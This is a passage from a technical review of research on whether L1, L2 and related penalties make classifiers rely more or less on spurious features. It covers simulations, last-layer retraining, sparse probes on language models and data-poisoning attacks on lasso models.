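| 0.001, set by hand | 0.002 |
| 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Plain L2, no estimate | 1.12 |

With an estimate of 0.70, the penalty achieves little more than plain L2. Kumar and colleagues prove that a rough estimate can be enough if the causes rank above the spurious features by a large enough factor. In their theorem, the overall size of the weights is fixed, the penalty can be as strong as necessary, and it applies to the size of each weight instead of its square. When each feature is a single number, this is a weighted L1 penalty. It would work much better in this example, because at an estimate of 0.70 the penalty for using S is 2.29/0.70 = 3.27, which exceeds the 3 for the causes. The weighted L1 penalty therefore removes S completely once the estimate falls below 0.76, while the squared version only shrinks its weight.

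In their experiments on synthetic sentences, altered digits and tweets, changing the spurious attribute moved the predictions less after training with their method than after ordinary training. They warn that the method has no guarantee when the label produces the inputs, as it does when S is Y plus noise.

### A spurious feature that replaces one penalised cause

L1 did well in one simulation, described in an appendix to Hong and colleagues' paper. The simulation has one unpenalised cause, C, and one penalised cause, U, and S combines the two. Hong and colleagues varied how strongly S correlated with U in training, then made S independent in the test data. The table gives the mean squared error on the test data.

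| Correlation of S with U | No penalty | L1 | L2 | EYE | Causal-effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.57 | 0.00 |
| 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 1.02 | 2.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.32 | 4.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 5.89 | 0.00 |

For L2 and EYE, the table supports Hong and colleagues' claim that regularisation fails when a shortcut correlates with unidentified causes. It does not support the claim for L1, which removed S in five of the six cases. In the sixth, L1's error was 0.2395, against 0.2396 without a penalty, so it did not amplify reliance on S.

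The results differ from the earlier simulation because S replaces a different number of penalised causes. The errors in the table closely match a set-up with Y = 2C + U and S = 2C + dU, where d rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 and S is not standardised. The paper's formula for S also includes noise, but the unpenalised models used S and still had no training error, so the noise must have been negligible. One unit of weight on S replaces d units of penalised weight, all of it on U. When d is below 1, using S raises the L1 penalty, so the model leaves S out. When d = 1, using S doesn't change the penalty, and the weights stay wherever training happened to put them.

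In the earlier simulation, a weight of 1 on S replaced a total weight of 3 on two penalised causes, and standardising reduced S's advantage without removing it. Here, standardising would remove the advantage entirely, because at d = 1 the standardised S would need a weight of 2.24 to replace a weight of 1 on U.

L2 does worse because it splits the weight between S and U, as in the one-cause example. The reconstructed set-up predicts an L2 error of 1.5 in the last row, close to the reported 1.48. EYE is meant to protect the known cause, C, but it does worst because it also penalises the weight on C, and S replaces two units of that weight. In the last row S equals Y, so moving all the weight to S cuts the EYE penalty from 3.24 to 2. The predicted error is then 6, and the reported error is 5.89.

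### Digits, sentences and hospital stays

In their tests on real data, Hong and colleagues again divided the inputs into known causes, unidentified causes and spurious features, and did not apply the L1 and L2 penalties to the known causes.

In their version of Colored-MNIST, the task is to classify whether a handwritten digit is below 5. In the training images, every low digit is green and every high digit is red. The colours are reversed in the test images. They trained one network to recognise the digit class and another to recognise the colour, and took 50 features from each. They took another 50 from a standard image network to serve as the unidentified causes. The final linear model took all 150 features as input.

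Raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the AUC on the test images by nearly 0.9. Since an AUC cannot exceed 1, the model must have gone from ranking the test digits almost exactly backwards to ranking them almost perfectly. Accuracy reportedly did not fall at the regularisation strengths that worked.

That success depends on how they sorted the features. Colour and digit class match perfectly in training, so nothing in those data favours one over the other. The digit features came from a network trained on separate images with random colours, and the penalty did not apply to them. Increasing λ therefore made the model rely more on features already known to be reliable. An analyst who applies the lasso to all the inputs does not have this prior information about which features are reliable.

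Even in this favourable case, L1, L2 and EYE pushed the weights on the unidentified causes close to zero and left the weights on the colour features widely spread. Hong and colleagues interpret this spread as continued reliance on colour. They suggest that test accuracy was still high because the known features were sufficient and the task was easy.

The second data set, MultiNLI, consists of sentence pairs in which the second sentence either follows from the first or contradicts it. The spurious feature is a negation word such as "not", which is associated with contradiction in the training pairs. This association is reversed in the test pairs. Values of λ above 0.01 reduced the weights on the negation features but also made the predictions worse. The negation features were partly correlated with the unidentified causes, and the known features alone were not sufficient for this data set.

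For the third, they used regression to predict how long patients would stay in intensive care from 19 clinical variables in the MIMIC-IV hospital database, and scored it by mean squared error. They generated ten spurious features from the length of stay itself, closely tied to it in training and random in testing. The penalties had trouble removing these features without making λ so large that the model could no longer predict. A model without a penalty would also have relied on them, because each is a noisy copy of the length of stay. The division into known and unidentified causes was also doubtful, since they counted a variable as known if its correlation with length of stay exceeded 0.1, which shows that it predicts length of stay but not that it causes it.

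The best λ varied widely across the three data sets, which Hong and colleagues could see by using shifted test data. An analyst with only training data would have to choose λ by cross-validation, which scores models higher when they keep the colour, the negation words and the ten copies.

### Can small perturbations expose a spurious feature?

LassoNet is a neural network with built-in L1-style feature selection. Each input has a direct linear connection to the output, and a penalty can set that connection to zero. The rest of the network can use an input only if its direct connection is nonzero. Huang and colleagues extended this to Adversarial LassoNet, which trains on both the original examples and copies shifted slightly in the direction that raises the loss most. They assume that some spurious features are sensitive to these shifts, so the penalty will remove them.

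One experiment compared the two methods on coloured digits whose colour predicts the label in training but not at test time. Reproducibility is the number of features selected in both of two separate runs, divided by the number selected in at least one of them.

| Method | Accuracy, training-like data | Accuracy after the shift | Reproducibility | Reported sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LassoNet | 84.6% | 47.3% | 0.456 | 0.969 |
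| Adversarial LassoNet | 85.5% | 51.7% | 0.519 | 0.966 |

The paper defines sparsity as the share of features kept, but its figures of about 97% make sense only as the share removed, which means that both methods kept about 3% of the features. If each method had kept 97%, the two sets would overlap by at least 94%, but the paper reports overlaps of 46% and 52%.

The gain under shift is 4.4 points over five runs, with spreads of 4.9 and 2.7 points for the two methods. If those spreads are standard deviations, the gain is about 1.8 standard errors, so chance could explain it. In the usual two-class version of this benchmark, guessing scores 50%, and neither method does clearly better than that. The comparison also lacks a network trained without the penalty, so it cannot show whether LassoNet's own selection increased the reliance on colour.

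Nudges may fail to expose a strong spurious feature for a more basic reason. In a linear classifier, a nudge of length ρ changes the output by at most ρ times the square root of the sum of squared weights. That limit depends on the size of the weights, not on whether the feature's link to the label will last. The colour of a digit covers many pixels, so a classifier can rely on colour while giving each pixel only a small weight. Small nudges can't turn red into green, so such a classifier can look very stable.

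In the four-cause example from the theory, training against nudges would even favour using the spurious summary S. A model with equal weights on S and the four causes is about 22% less sensitive to the worst nudge, relative to the spread of its output, than the model with the correct causal weights. Training against nudges resembles adding an L2 penalty in this respect. It can help remove features that fit noise, which may be why the selected sets became more reproducible.

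The adversarial version can also remove too much. Huang and colleagues tested it on 87 laser spectra used for lung-cancer screening, each with 1,264 measurements. It did better with about 250 features (76.4% against 62.1%) but much worse with about 120 (52.9% against 72.1%). The test set was a fifth of the data, or about 17 people, so both differences are uncertain.

A more informative test is to change the suspected feature by a realistic amount, for instance by recolouring the digit, and see whether the prediction changes. This test requires knowing which feature to suspect.

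### The lasso against other selection methods

In *Stable Prediction via Leveraging Seed Variable* (2020), Li, Cui and colleagues compared the lasso with other ways of ranking features. They simulated 2,000 examples with 10 to 80 inputs, 30% of which were causes of the outcome. They planted one spurious feature by biased sampling, keeping an example with high probability only if the feature's value was close to the outcome. In some test environments they reversed the bias, which reversed the feature's correlation with the outcome.

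Their own method starts from one known cause, the seed. Two independent causes of the same outcome become correlated among examples that share that outcome. For instance, if two numbers must add up to a fixed total, a larger first number means a smaller second one. A feature tied only to the outcome is not correlated with the seed among those examples. The method therefore needs only one test per feature, but it assumes that the causes are independent of all the other inputs.

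Each method selected as many features as there were causes. The table shows root mean squared error, averaged over the test environments.

| Inputs | Causes the lasso found | Lasso's rank for the planted feature | Lasso error | Seed-variable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 3 | 3rd | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5 of 6 | 1st | 1.06 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 6 of 12 | 1st | 1.17 | 0.88 |
| 80 | 3 of 24 | 1st | 1.18 | 1.02 |

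With 20 inputs, the lasso found five of the six causes, and the only wrong feature it selected was the planted one. Including that feature raised the error from 0.64 to 1.06, and the variation in error between environments rose about elevenfold, from 0.049 to 0.541. The planted feature was useful in environments where the bias resembled that in the training data, so the lasso and the other predictive methods did better there than the seed-variable method.

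Other methods failed too. A random forest and a filter based on mutual information, which measures statistical dependence, both ranked the planted feature first at every size, including the one where the lasso ranked it third. The biased sampling makes the feature endogenous, so least squares without a penalty would also use it, but Li and colleagues did not include such a model. Their results show that the lasso fails to screen out a strong endogenous feature, but not that it increases reliance on one.

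A larger comparison on real data had similar results. Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection*, propose a method that generates many candidate feature sets and favours those whose error is low and similar across environments. They compared it with the lasso and six other selectors on 12 data sets, creating the environments by splitting the data or transforming groups of features. They had each method choose the same number of features, then trained a new model with an L2 penalty on those features. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the lasso's choice of features separately from the effect of its shrinkage on their weights.

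The lasso came second to last on nine of the 12 data sets, ahead only of a filter based on mutual information. On the other three it also beat a gradient-based search for stable features. The new method came first on all 12. Most of the gaps between the lasso and the standard methods that beat it were small. On the German credit data, where a perfect score would be 1, the lasso scored 0.680, a random forest 0.695 and the new method 0.725. Malarkkan and colleagues report a score of 0.762 for the full version of their method on credit-card data in the main comparison, but 0.725 in a separate table. The lower figure is exactly the lasso's score on the same data, so gaps of this size deserve little weight.

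They did not plant a known spurious feature, so a low score could mean either that the lasso chose unstable features or that it chose less informative ones. Their analysis of how much performance varied between environments might have distinguished between these explanations, but it did not include the lasso.

### How the planting affects the verdict

Planting a spurious feature is the most direct way to measure how much a penalty increases a classifier's reliance on it, but the researcher also chooses the feature's form, and that choice can determine which penalty looks safer.

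*Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2* compares digit-recognition networks trained with an L2 limit, which applies to the sum of squared weights, and networks with a separate limit on each weight. The shortcut planted in the data occupied either four input coordinates or 196. When it pointed the wrong way at test time, the networks with separate limits were more accurate than those with the L2 limit if the shortcut occupied four coordinates, but less accurate if it occupied 196. Going from four coordinates to 196 changed the accuracy difference between the two limits by 55.6 percentage points. Capping each weight separately leaves little room for the shortcut when only four weights can carry it, but the total they can carry grows with the number of weights and is large at 196.

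The study did not test L1, which should show the opposite pattern because it favours concentrated signals. If the shortcut's total strength, measured by the sum of squares, stays the same, spreading it evenly over 196 coordinates instead of four makes the L1 penalty for using it seven times as large and leaves the L2 penalty unchanged. Sound experiments could therefore reach opposite conclusions about L1, which will tend to do badly when the planted feature is a single bright pixel but may protect the model when it is a faint pattern across the whole image.

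Experiments with planted features also don't show how often real data contain the kind of feature that L1 favours. *Fairness is Not Flat* (2026), a paper on removing biased features, offers a possible example from real data. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.05 removed education and hours worked from a classifier and kept only whether the person was a husband. Being a husband combines sex with marital status and tends to go with age, so it could be a natural summary feature. It could also just be the strongest single predictor, which the lasso always selects first. We would need to know its weight in the same model without the penalty to tell which explanation is right.

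## Experiments on features inside trained neural networks

The experiments with planted features mostly applied the L1 penalty to inputs that a person had measured or constructed. The same penalty can also select among the features that a neural network learns. In most network classifiers, the earlier layers turn a photograph or a sentence into a list of numbers, called activations, and a final linear layer takes these as its inputs. If a researcher freezes the earlier layers, training the last one is ordinary linear classification. In the image network ResNet-50, the last layer takes 2,048 activations, each the output of one neuron.

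Selection is harder to interpret with learned features than with measured inputs, because learned features don't have names such as "background", and one neuron may respond to both a bird and the water behind it.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether networks that rely on a background also learn to recognise the object. They trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, where the background matches the bird in 95% of training images. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images but 93.7% when they replaced every background with plain grey. A network trained without any mismatched images scored 38.4% and 94% on the same two tests. Both networks could recognise the birds, but their last layers gave too much weight to the background.

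Their remedy, Deep Feature Reweighting, replaces the last layer with one trained on group-balanced data. They took these data from the validation set, keeping every example of the smallest group and an equal number from each other group. They standardised the activations and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. They repeated this for ten random balanced subsets, averaged the weights, and chose the penalty strength λ by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

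| Task | Spurious feature | Worst-group accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: land bird or water bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA: blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI: how two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments: toxic comment or not | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

Average accuracy fell by between 0.7 and 4.9 points.

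The L1 penalty contributed less of the gain than retraining on balanced data. Without the penalty, the retrained layer reached 87.7% on Waterbirds and 86.0% on CelebA, so retraining accounts for about 13 of the 18 points gained on Waterbirds and 39 of the 41 on CelebA, and the penalty for the rest. The comparison did not include an L2 penalty, so the L1 penalty's share could come from shrinking the weights rather than from setting some to zero.

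Kirichenko and colleagues added the penalty because the balanced sets are small. On Waterbirds they had about 500 examples for 2,048 features. With that few examples, about 100 of 2,048 features unrelated to the label would correlate with it more strongly than 0.09 by chance. Without a penalty, the classifier can use all of them.

It also matters whether the earlier layers were trained on the balanced examples. When the researchers took the balanced set from the training data instead, the result on CelebA was only 80.7%. It was 89.0% when they trained the earlier layers without any blond men and then trained the last layer on a balanced subset of the training data.

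### The same penalty on biased and balanced data

The cow photographs show why the penalty can help in this setting. In the original data, the lasso at λ = 0.36 keeps only the background. In balanced data, cows and camels each stand on grass half the time, so the background no longer correlates with the label and the lasso leaves it out at every λ. At λ = 0.36, the shape now has a weight of 0.34. The penalty keeps the best single predictor in both datasets, and balancing the groups changes that predictor from the background to the shape.

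With unlimited balanced data, a classifier without a penalty would ignore the background too. In a small balanced sample, a neuron that tracks the background may, like any unrelated feature, correlate with the label by chance, and the L1 penalty removes such features. On biased data, the same neuron would be among the last the penalty removes.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, provide evidence that most of the benefit of retraining the last layer comes from balance in the held-out data. Earlier researchers had reported that retraining helped even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. Hill and colleagues first suspected that this was because the activations of each class shrink towards a single point during training but stay spread out on new data. They found no strong sign of this within the usual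 training time.

They then varied the group balance of both data sets, from minority groups a twentieth the size of the majority groups up to equal size, keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining tended to improve on ordinary training only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and a worse-balanced held-out set lowered worst-group accuracy. A network trained from the start on data with a given balance scored about as well as one with only its last layer retrained at that balance. The correlation between the two scores exceeded 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

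This also explains some of the earlier successes. The standard Waterbirds validation set is much better balanced than the training set, so researchers who retrained on it unintentionally balanced the groups. Another method gives extra weight to examples that the first network gets wrong, which are mostly minority examples.

Balancing the groups can also reduce worst-group accuracy, as it did on MultiNLI when the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues used no explicit penalty, and the L1 comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues used only balanced data. A direct test of the argument about cows would vary both the penalty and the group balance, and measure whether the penalty lowers worst-group accuracy on biased activations and raises it on balanced ones.

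### Neurons that mix two signals

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined which features the last layer keeps after retraining. They used Waterbirds and a set of skin photographs in which nearly half of the benign cases, but none of the malignant ones, have a coloured patch stuck to the skin. Retraining set 65% of the last-layer weights to zero on Waterbirds and 96% on the skin data.

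Heat maps suggested three types of neuron. Some responded to the patch or the edge of the image, and retraining removed them. Some responded only to the lesion. Others responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one, and retraining kept some of these with large weights. Le and colleagues conclude that the spurious feature can still influence the classifier, even though its worst-group accuracy rose from 64% to 86%. They warn that heat maps may be inaccurate.

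Removing the neurons that respond only to the spurious feature can do harm. In an invented example, the data are perfectly balanced and the network has two useful neurons. One responds only to the background, and the other, a mixed neuron, outputs the sum of a bird signal and an equally strong background signal. A classifier can recover the bird signal by subtracting the background neuron's output from the mixed neuron's. The table shows how much each signal affects the classifier's output when both neurons are standardised and the loss is half the mean squared error.

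| Training | Effect of the bird | Effect of the background |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 0 |
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| L1, λ = 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| L1, λ = 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| L2, λ = 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

Once λ reaches about 0.29, the lasso drops the background neuron. The classifier then depends on the background as much as on the bird, and it cannot classify an image in which the two indicate different classes. Reliance on the background has risen from zero because the penalty removed the neuron that cancelled the background's effect, even though neither weight has grown. Under L2, the background's effect always stays below the bird's. If the network also has a neuron that responds only to the bird, the lasso uses only that neuron at every λ.

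Le and colleagues did not test for this effect, and their accuracy figures suggest a different problem. The table gives the accuracy for each group of skin photographs.

| Group | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The retrained classifier does 13 points better on malignant lesions with patches than on those without, though it should do worse if it treated a patch as a sign of a benign lesion. None of the photographs of malignant lesions had a real patch, so the researchers pasted patches onto some of them for both retraining and testing. The classifier may have learned to recognise the pasting, which would be a new spurious feature that balancing introduced.

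### Selecting from every layer

The last hidden layer may already have lost useful information from earlier layers. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore selected features from all layers of a ResNet-50. They used the group lasso, a relative of the L1 penalty that shrinks all the weights leaving a feature as one block. They fitted it on group-balanced data, kept the features with the largest blocks of weights, and trained a new linear classifier on balanced data that the network had not seen. The table compares this method's worst-group accuracy with that of ordinary last-layer retraining, over five runs. HAM10000 is a set of skin-lesion photographs.

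| Data set | Last layer only | Selected from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0% (± 0.7) | 88.6% (± 0.5) |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% (± 0.4) | 90.9% (± 0.5) |
| HAM10000 | 67.3% (± 2.6) | 69.7% (± 1.8) |

If the spreads are standard deviations, the loss on Waterbirds is about seven standard errors, while the gain on HAM10000 is under two and could be chance. Hameed and colleagues nevertheless describe the Waterbirds result as very close to the baseline. The gain on CelebA is less likely to be chance, but it could come from the earlier layers' features, the group lasso's selection, or the new method's additional tuning, since the experiment changed all three together.

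They also ran the selection on unbalanced data, and it took more features from the early layers, which they attribute to strong spurious features there. This explanation is plausible because early layers tend to respond to colours and textures. However, they report only which layers the features came from. They did not measure whether those features track the spurious attribute, or how accurate a classifier built on them would be. The finding shows that balance changes which features the group lasso selects, but not that the features selected from unbalanced data are worse.

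### Adding a penalty that spreads

Sparse selection can also discard core features that resemble each other. *Elastic Representation* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a photograph of a seabird on land. When a network was trained with only a sparsity-like penalty, its heat map concentrated on the bird's head and partly missed the wing. Such a network might fail when something hides the head.

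Elastic Representation combines two penalties, much as the elastic net does, but applies them to a network's activations instead of its weights. The activations form a table with one row per image and one column per feature. The table's singular values measure how strongly the activations vary along each independent direction. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, so penalising it acts like an L1 penalty on directions and eliminates weak ones. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of their squares, so penalising it acts like an L2 penalty.

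Wen and colleagues first tested plain L1 and L2 penalties on synthetic data from four environments, three for training and one for testing. The spurious features depended only on the environment and had no effect on the outcome. The table gives averages over 50 trials.

| Penalty | Error, training-like data | Error, new environment | Core weights set to zero | Spurious weights set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
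| None | 29.3 | 63.9 | – | – |
| L1 | 3.3 | 12.8 | 49% | 68% |
| L2 | 3.6 | 13.6 | – | – |
| L1 and L2 | 3.2 | 11.8 | 35% | 56% |

L1 alone removed nearly half of the core features. Adding L2 restored some of them, but also some of the spurious ones, and reduced the error in the new environment by only 1.0, well within the standard errors of about 4. All three penalties did far better than no penalty, largely because the unpenalised model had memorised its training data, as its error on training-like data shows. In this test, L1 reduced the damage from spurious features by reducing overfitting.

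They also prove that the elastic net keeps two positively correlated features over a wider range of λ than the lasso does. With a correlation of 0.8 and unpenalised weights of 0.2 and 0.6, the lasso drops the weaker feature at λ = 0.36. Adding an L2 penalty of strength 0.25 keeps that feature in the model until the L1 strength reaches 0.59. The proof applies whichever feature is spurious, so the L2 penalty helps keep the weaker feature whether it is the wing, a core feature, or the background, a spurious one.

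On real data, the full method improved worst-group accuracy over ordinary training from 70.0% to 79.8% on Waterbirds, from 45.0% to 52.6% on CelebA and from 58.2% to 60.5% on CivilComments. Adding the spreading penalty to the nuclear norm improved accuracy by 1.0, 8.5 and 1.2 points respectively over the nuclear norm alone. When Wen and colleagues combined the penalties with training methods that already correct for small groups, the spreading penalty added 0 to 2 points.

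Some of the larger gains may have other causes. The figures for ordinary training came from earlier papers. In the paper's own runs, a plain L2 penalty on the last layer's weights reached 78.9% on Waterbirds, almost as high as the full method. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 97.1% to 89.5%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the method sacrifices little overall performance.

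### When dense models overuse weak features

A dense model can also rely too much on features that a sparse one would drop. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) studied classifiers that predict one class more often than it occurs. They call this excess "bias amplification"; the term does not refer to greater reliance on a spurious feature. They found that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, gives too much weight to weakly predictive features when data are scarce. If more of these features favour one class than the other, their errors add up and the classifier over-predicts that class.

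Their best remedy was to prune the model after training. They kept the features with the strongest influence towards each class and set the remaining weights to zero. They chose how many features to keep by making the excess as small as possible without lowering training accuracy. They compared this with an L1 penalty whose strength they chose by the same rule. The table shows results for three of their eight data sets for linear models, with the excess in percentage points and the accuracy in brackets.

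| Data set | No selection | Pruning after training | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 47.3 (52.7%) | 10.0 (90.2%) | 28.1 (71.3%) |
| Colon | 23.1 (58.5%) | 22.6 (58.7%) | 35.5 (64.5%) |
| Synthetic | 24.1 (74.9%) | 23.6 (74.8%) | 5.7 (71.4%) |

Pruning left a smaller excess than L1 on six of the eight datasets. L1 reduced the excess on five, left it unchanged on two and increased it on the colon data. On a deep network that classified celebrities as attractive or not, pruning the last layer cut the excess from 7.7 points to 0.2, but Leino and colleagues did not test L1 on that network.

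One likely reason for the difference is that pruning leaves the strong features' weights unchanged, while L1 shrinks them along with the weak ones. Pruning has the same advantage over the lasso in the four-cause example. But none of these tests involved a distribution shift, and the weak features were genuinely predictive. The results therefore show that using too many features can hurt performance, not how to remove spurious ones.

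Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that sparsity and robustness rose together when they increased the learning rate, which is the size of each training step. Across several architectures and data sets, networks trained with larger steps relied less on spurious features and kept more of their accuracy after 10% to 90% of their neurons were removed. Large learning rates did at least as well as the alternatives the researchers tried, including L1 and L2 penalties, and combining large learning rates with those penalties sometimes gave better results still.

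Their explanation begins early in training, when the network has learned the spurious feature but not yet the core one. Large training steps make its outputs grow quickly, so it becomes very confident, even on the few examples where the spurious feature predicts the wrong class. The usual classification loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose there are two classes and 2.5% of examples conflict with the spurious feature. If the network scores its predicted class 2 higher than the other, the conflicting examples contribute 30% of the total loss. If the gap is 5, they contribute 95%. The next steps then mostly correct the errors on those examples, almost as if the groups had been balanced.

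The peak share of the training loss that came from conflicting examples correlated strongly with accuracy on unbiased test data, which supports this account. Barsbey and colleagues acknowledge that the account is not yet complete, but their results count against treating sparsity as a sign that a network relies on spurious features. The training process that produced the sparsity here also weakened the spurious feature.

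### Sparse probes on language models

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a language model's activations, for instance to detect whether a text mentions a politician. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, nearly all of which are zero for any given text. Ideally, each latent represents one recognisable concept, so a probe could use the few relevant latents and ignore the rest.

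Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification tasks, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they picked the sparse autoencoder latents whose averages differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. The main baseline was a logistic regression with an L2 penalty on the original activations. Adding the sparse probes to a set of five standard methods did not consistently improve performance when data was plentiful, when it was scarce or when the classes were unbalanced.

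They then tested the probes on eight tasks under distribution shift. They translated the text in some tasks, altered names or substituted cartoon characters for historical figures in others, and used existing harder versions of two language tests. The sparse probes often generalised worse than the baseline. Because the sparse probes differed from the baseline in their features as well as their penalty, the comparison cannot show how much of the gap L1 caused. The first step also selects latents by their association with the label, which would favour a spurious latent even without L1.

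Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether spurious latents explained the sparse probes' poor performance on three tasks. One language model wrote a description of each of the eight top latents, and another ranked them by relevance. For the task of detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence, the second model ranked a latent for mentions of living rooms first and one for scientific equipment last. Cutting the probe from eight latents to the most relevant one raised the AUC under shift by 0.024 on that task and by 0.052 on a second. On the third task, identifying whether a historical figure was a politician, they report an increase of 0.077 but conclude that the task needs all eight latents, which makes sense only if the AUC fell.

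Spurious latents therefore explain at most part of the failure. Kantamneni and colleagues also consider the possibility that a relevant latent stops activating when the wording changes. For example, a latent for the English phrase "living room" may stay at zero when the phrase is translated into another language. A probe that relies on that latent alone then has no other input to use.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) found a similar pattern when it tested whether a model's activations can be used to predict if a question is answerable. On data like the training data, the best single sparse autoencoder latents were about 80% accurate and ordinary linear probes about 90%. Results varied widely on other data sets. A few latents matched the linear probe on one of them, but most of the top latents did not transfer well, so accuracy on the training task was a poor guide to which latents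 would. Linear probes from different training runs pointed in nearly the same direction, whereas the top latents had little in common with one another.

Sparse autoencoders have done better when researchers could identify the spurious feature. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) trained one on the last hidden layer of image networks, with an L1 penalty on the latents and no class labels. They then used a small set of images labelled for the spurious feature to find the 1% of latents that correlated most strongly with it, and set those to zero. The autoencoder converted the remaining latents back into activations for the original, unchanged classifier.

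The table shows worst-group accuracy with 25 labelled images from each of the four groups. The skin photographs again show benign and malignant lesions, with and without coloured patches.

| Network and data | Original | Last-layer retraining | Spurious latents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 78.4% | 83.3% |
| ResNet-50, skin | 33.5% | 20.6% | 74.9% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2% | 58.4% | 41.2% |
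| AlexNet, skin | 38.6% | 47.0% | 52.8% |

Last-layer retraining made ResNet-50 worse on the skin photographs, even though the retraining data were balanced between groups. That balance does not prevent chance correlations when only 100 examples are used to fit weights on 2,048 features. With 200 labelled images per group, retraining reached 73.0% on the same photographs, close to the 74.8% from removing latents.

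Ahsan and colleagues used sparsity to separate the signals, then used labelled images to decide which ones to remove. The lasso makes that decision from a feature's association with the class label, which spurious features also have. Ahsan and colleagues' method still depends on how well the autoencoder separates the signals. On AlexNet, an older and simpler network, it improved Waterbirds accuracy by 21 points but was still 17 points behind retraining the last layer.

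## Attacks on sparse classifiers

Spurious features usually mislead a classifier by accident, but security researchers study people who cause the same failure on purpose. In a poisoning attack, someone adds misleading examples to the training data, which creates a correlation that will not hold when the classifier is used. In an evasion attack, someone changes the features that a trained classifier reads, as a spammer does by rewording a message. Poisoning is a practical risk when a system learns from outsiders' data, as some spam filters do when they retrain on emails that their users have labelled.

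Much of the direct work on sparse classifiers dates from 2008 to 2017, so its spam and malware data are out of date, but the mathematics of the penalties still applies.

### Poisoning the selected set

In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) attacked the lasso, ridge regression and the elastic net. The models classified PDF files as harmful or harmless from the counts of 114 keywords. The researchers added up to 75 files to each model's 300 training files, or up to 20% of the total, and adjusted the added files to raise the model's error as much as possible.

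At 20% poisoning, the lasso's error on 5,000 test files rose from about 2% to about 20%. The errors of ridge and the elastic net rose slightly less. Copying random training files and reversing their labels did much less damage.

The set of top features changed well before the poisoning reached 20%. Xiao and colleagues compared the 30 features with the largest weights before and after the attack, using an index that is 1 when the two sets are identical and 0 when they share only as many features as expected by chance, here about eight. For the lasso, the index fell almost to zero when less than 5% of the training data was poisoned, or at most 15 added files. The attack worked about as well when the attacker had only similar files, not the training files themselves.

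Xiao and colleagues conclude that an attacker can almost arbitrarily control which features the lasso selects. Their index shows that an attacker can scramble the selection, but they did not test whether the attacker can make the lasso select a particular feature.

They explain the lasso's weakness in terms of variance (error from random variation in the sample) and bias (systematic error). Selecting fewer features lowers the variance but raises the bias. This helps against random noise, but poisoned examples introduce a systematic bias, to which a sparse model may be more exposed. The same reasoning applies to endogenous features, whose effect does not average out in larger samples. However, ridge did almost as badly in this experiment, and there was no unpenalised model for comparison, so the results do not show that the L1 penalty made the damage worse.

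In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) object that the earlier study kept the penalty strength λ constant however strong the attack was. They trained logistic regression to separate pairs of image classes, such as aeroplanes and frogs, and replaced up to 35% of the 5,000 training images with poisoned ones. When they chose λ using 500 to 1,000 trusted images, λ increased with the amount of poisoning, and the test error rose only moderately. L1 and L2 helped about equally. The attacks did much more damage when there was no penalty, or when λ stayed at the value that cross-validation had chosen on clean data.

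In these tests, an L1 penalty made a misleading correlation less harmful than in the same model without the penalty. This benefit depends on the trusted images, which lack the planted correlation. Cross-validation on the poisoned data would not expose that correlation.

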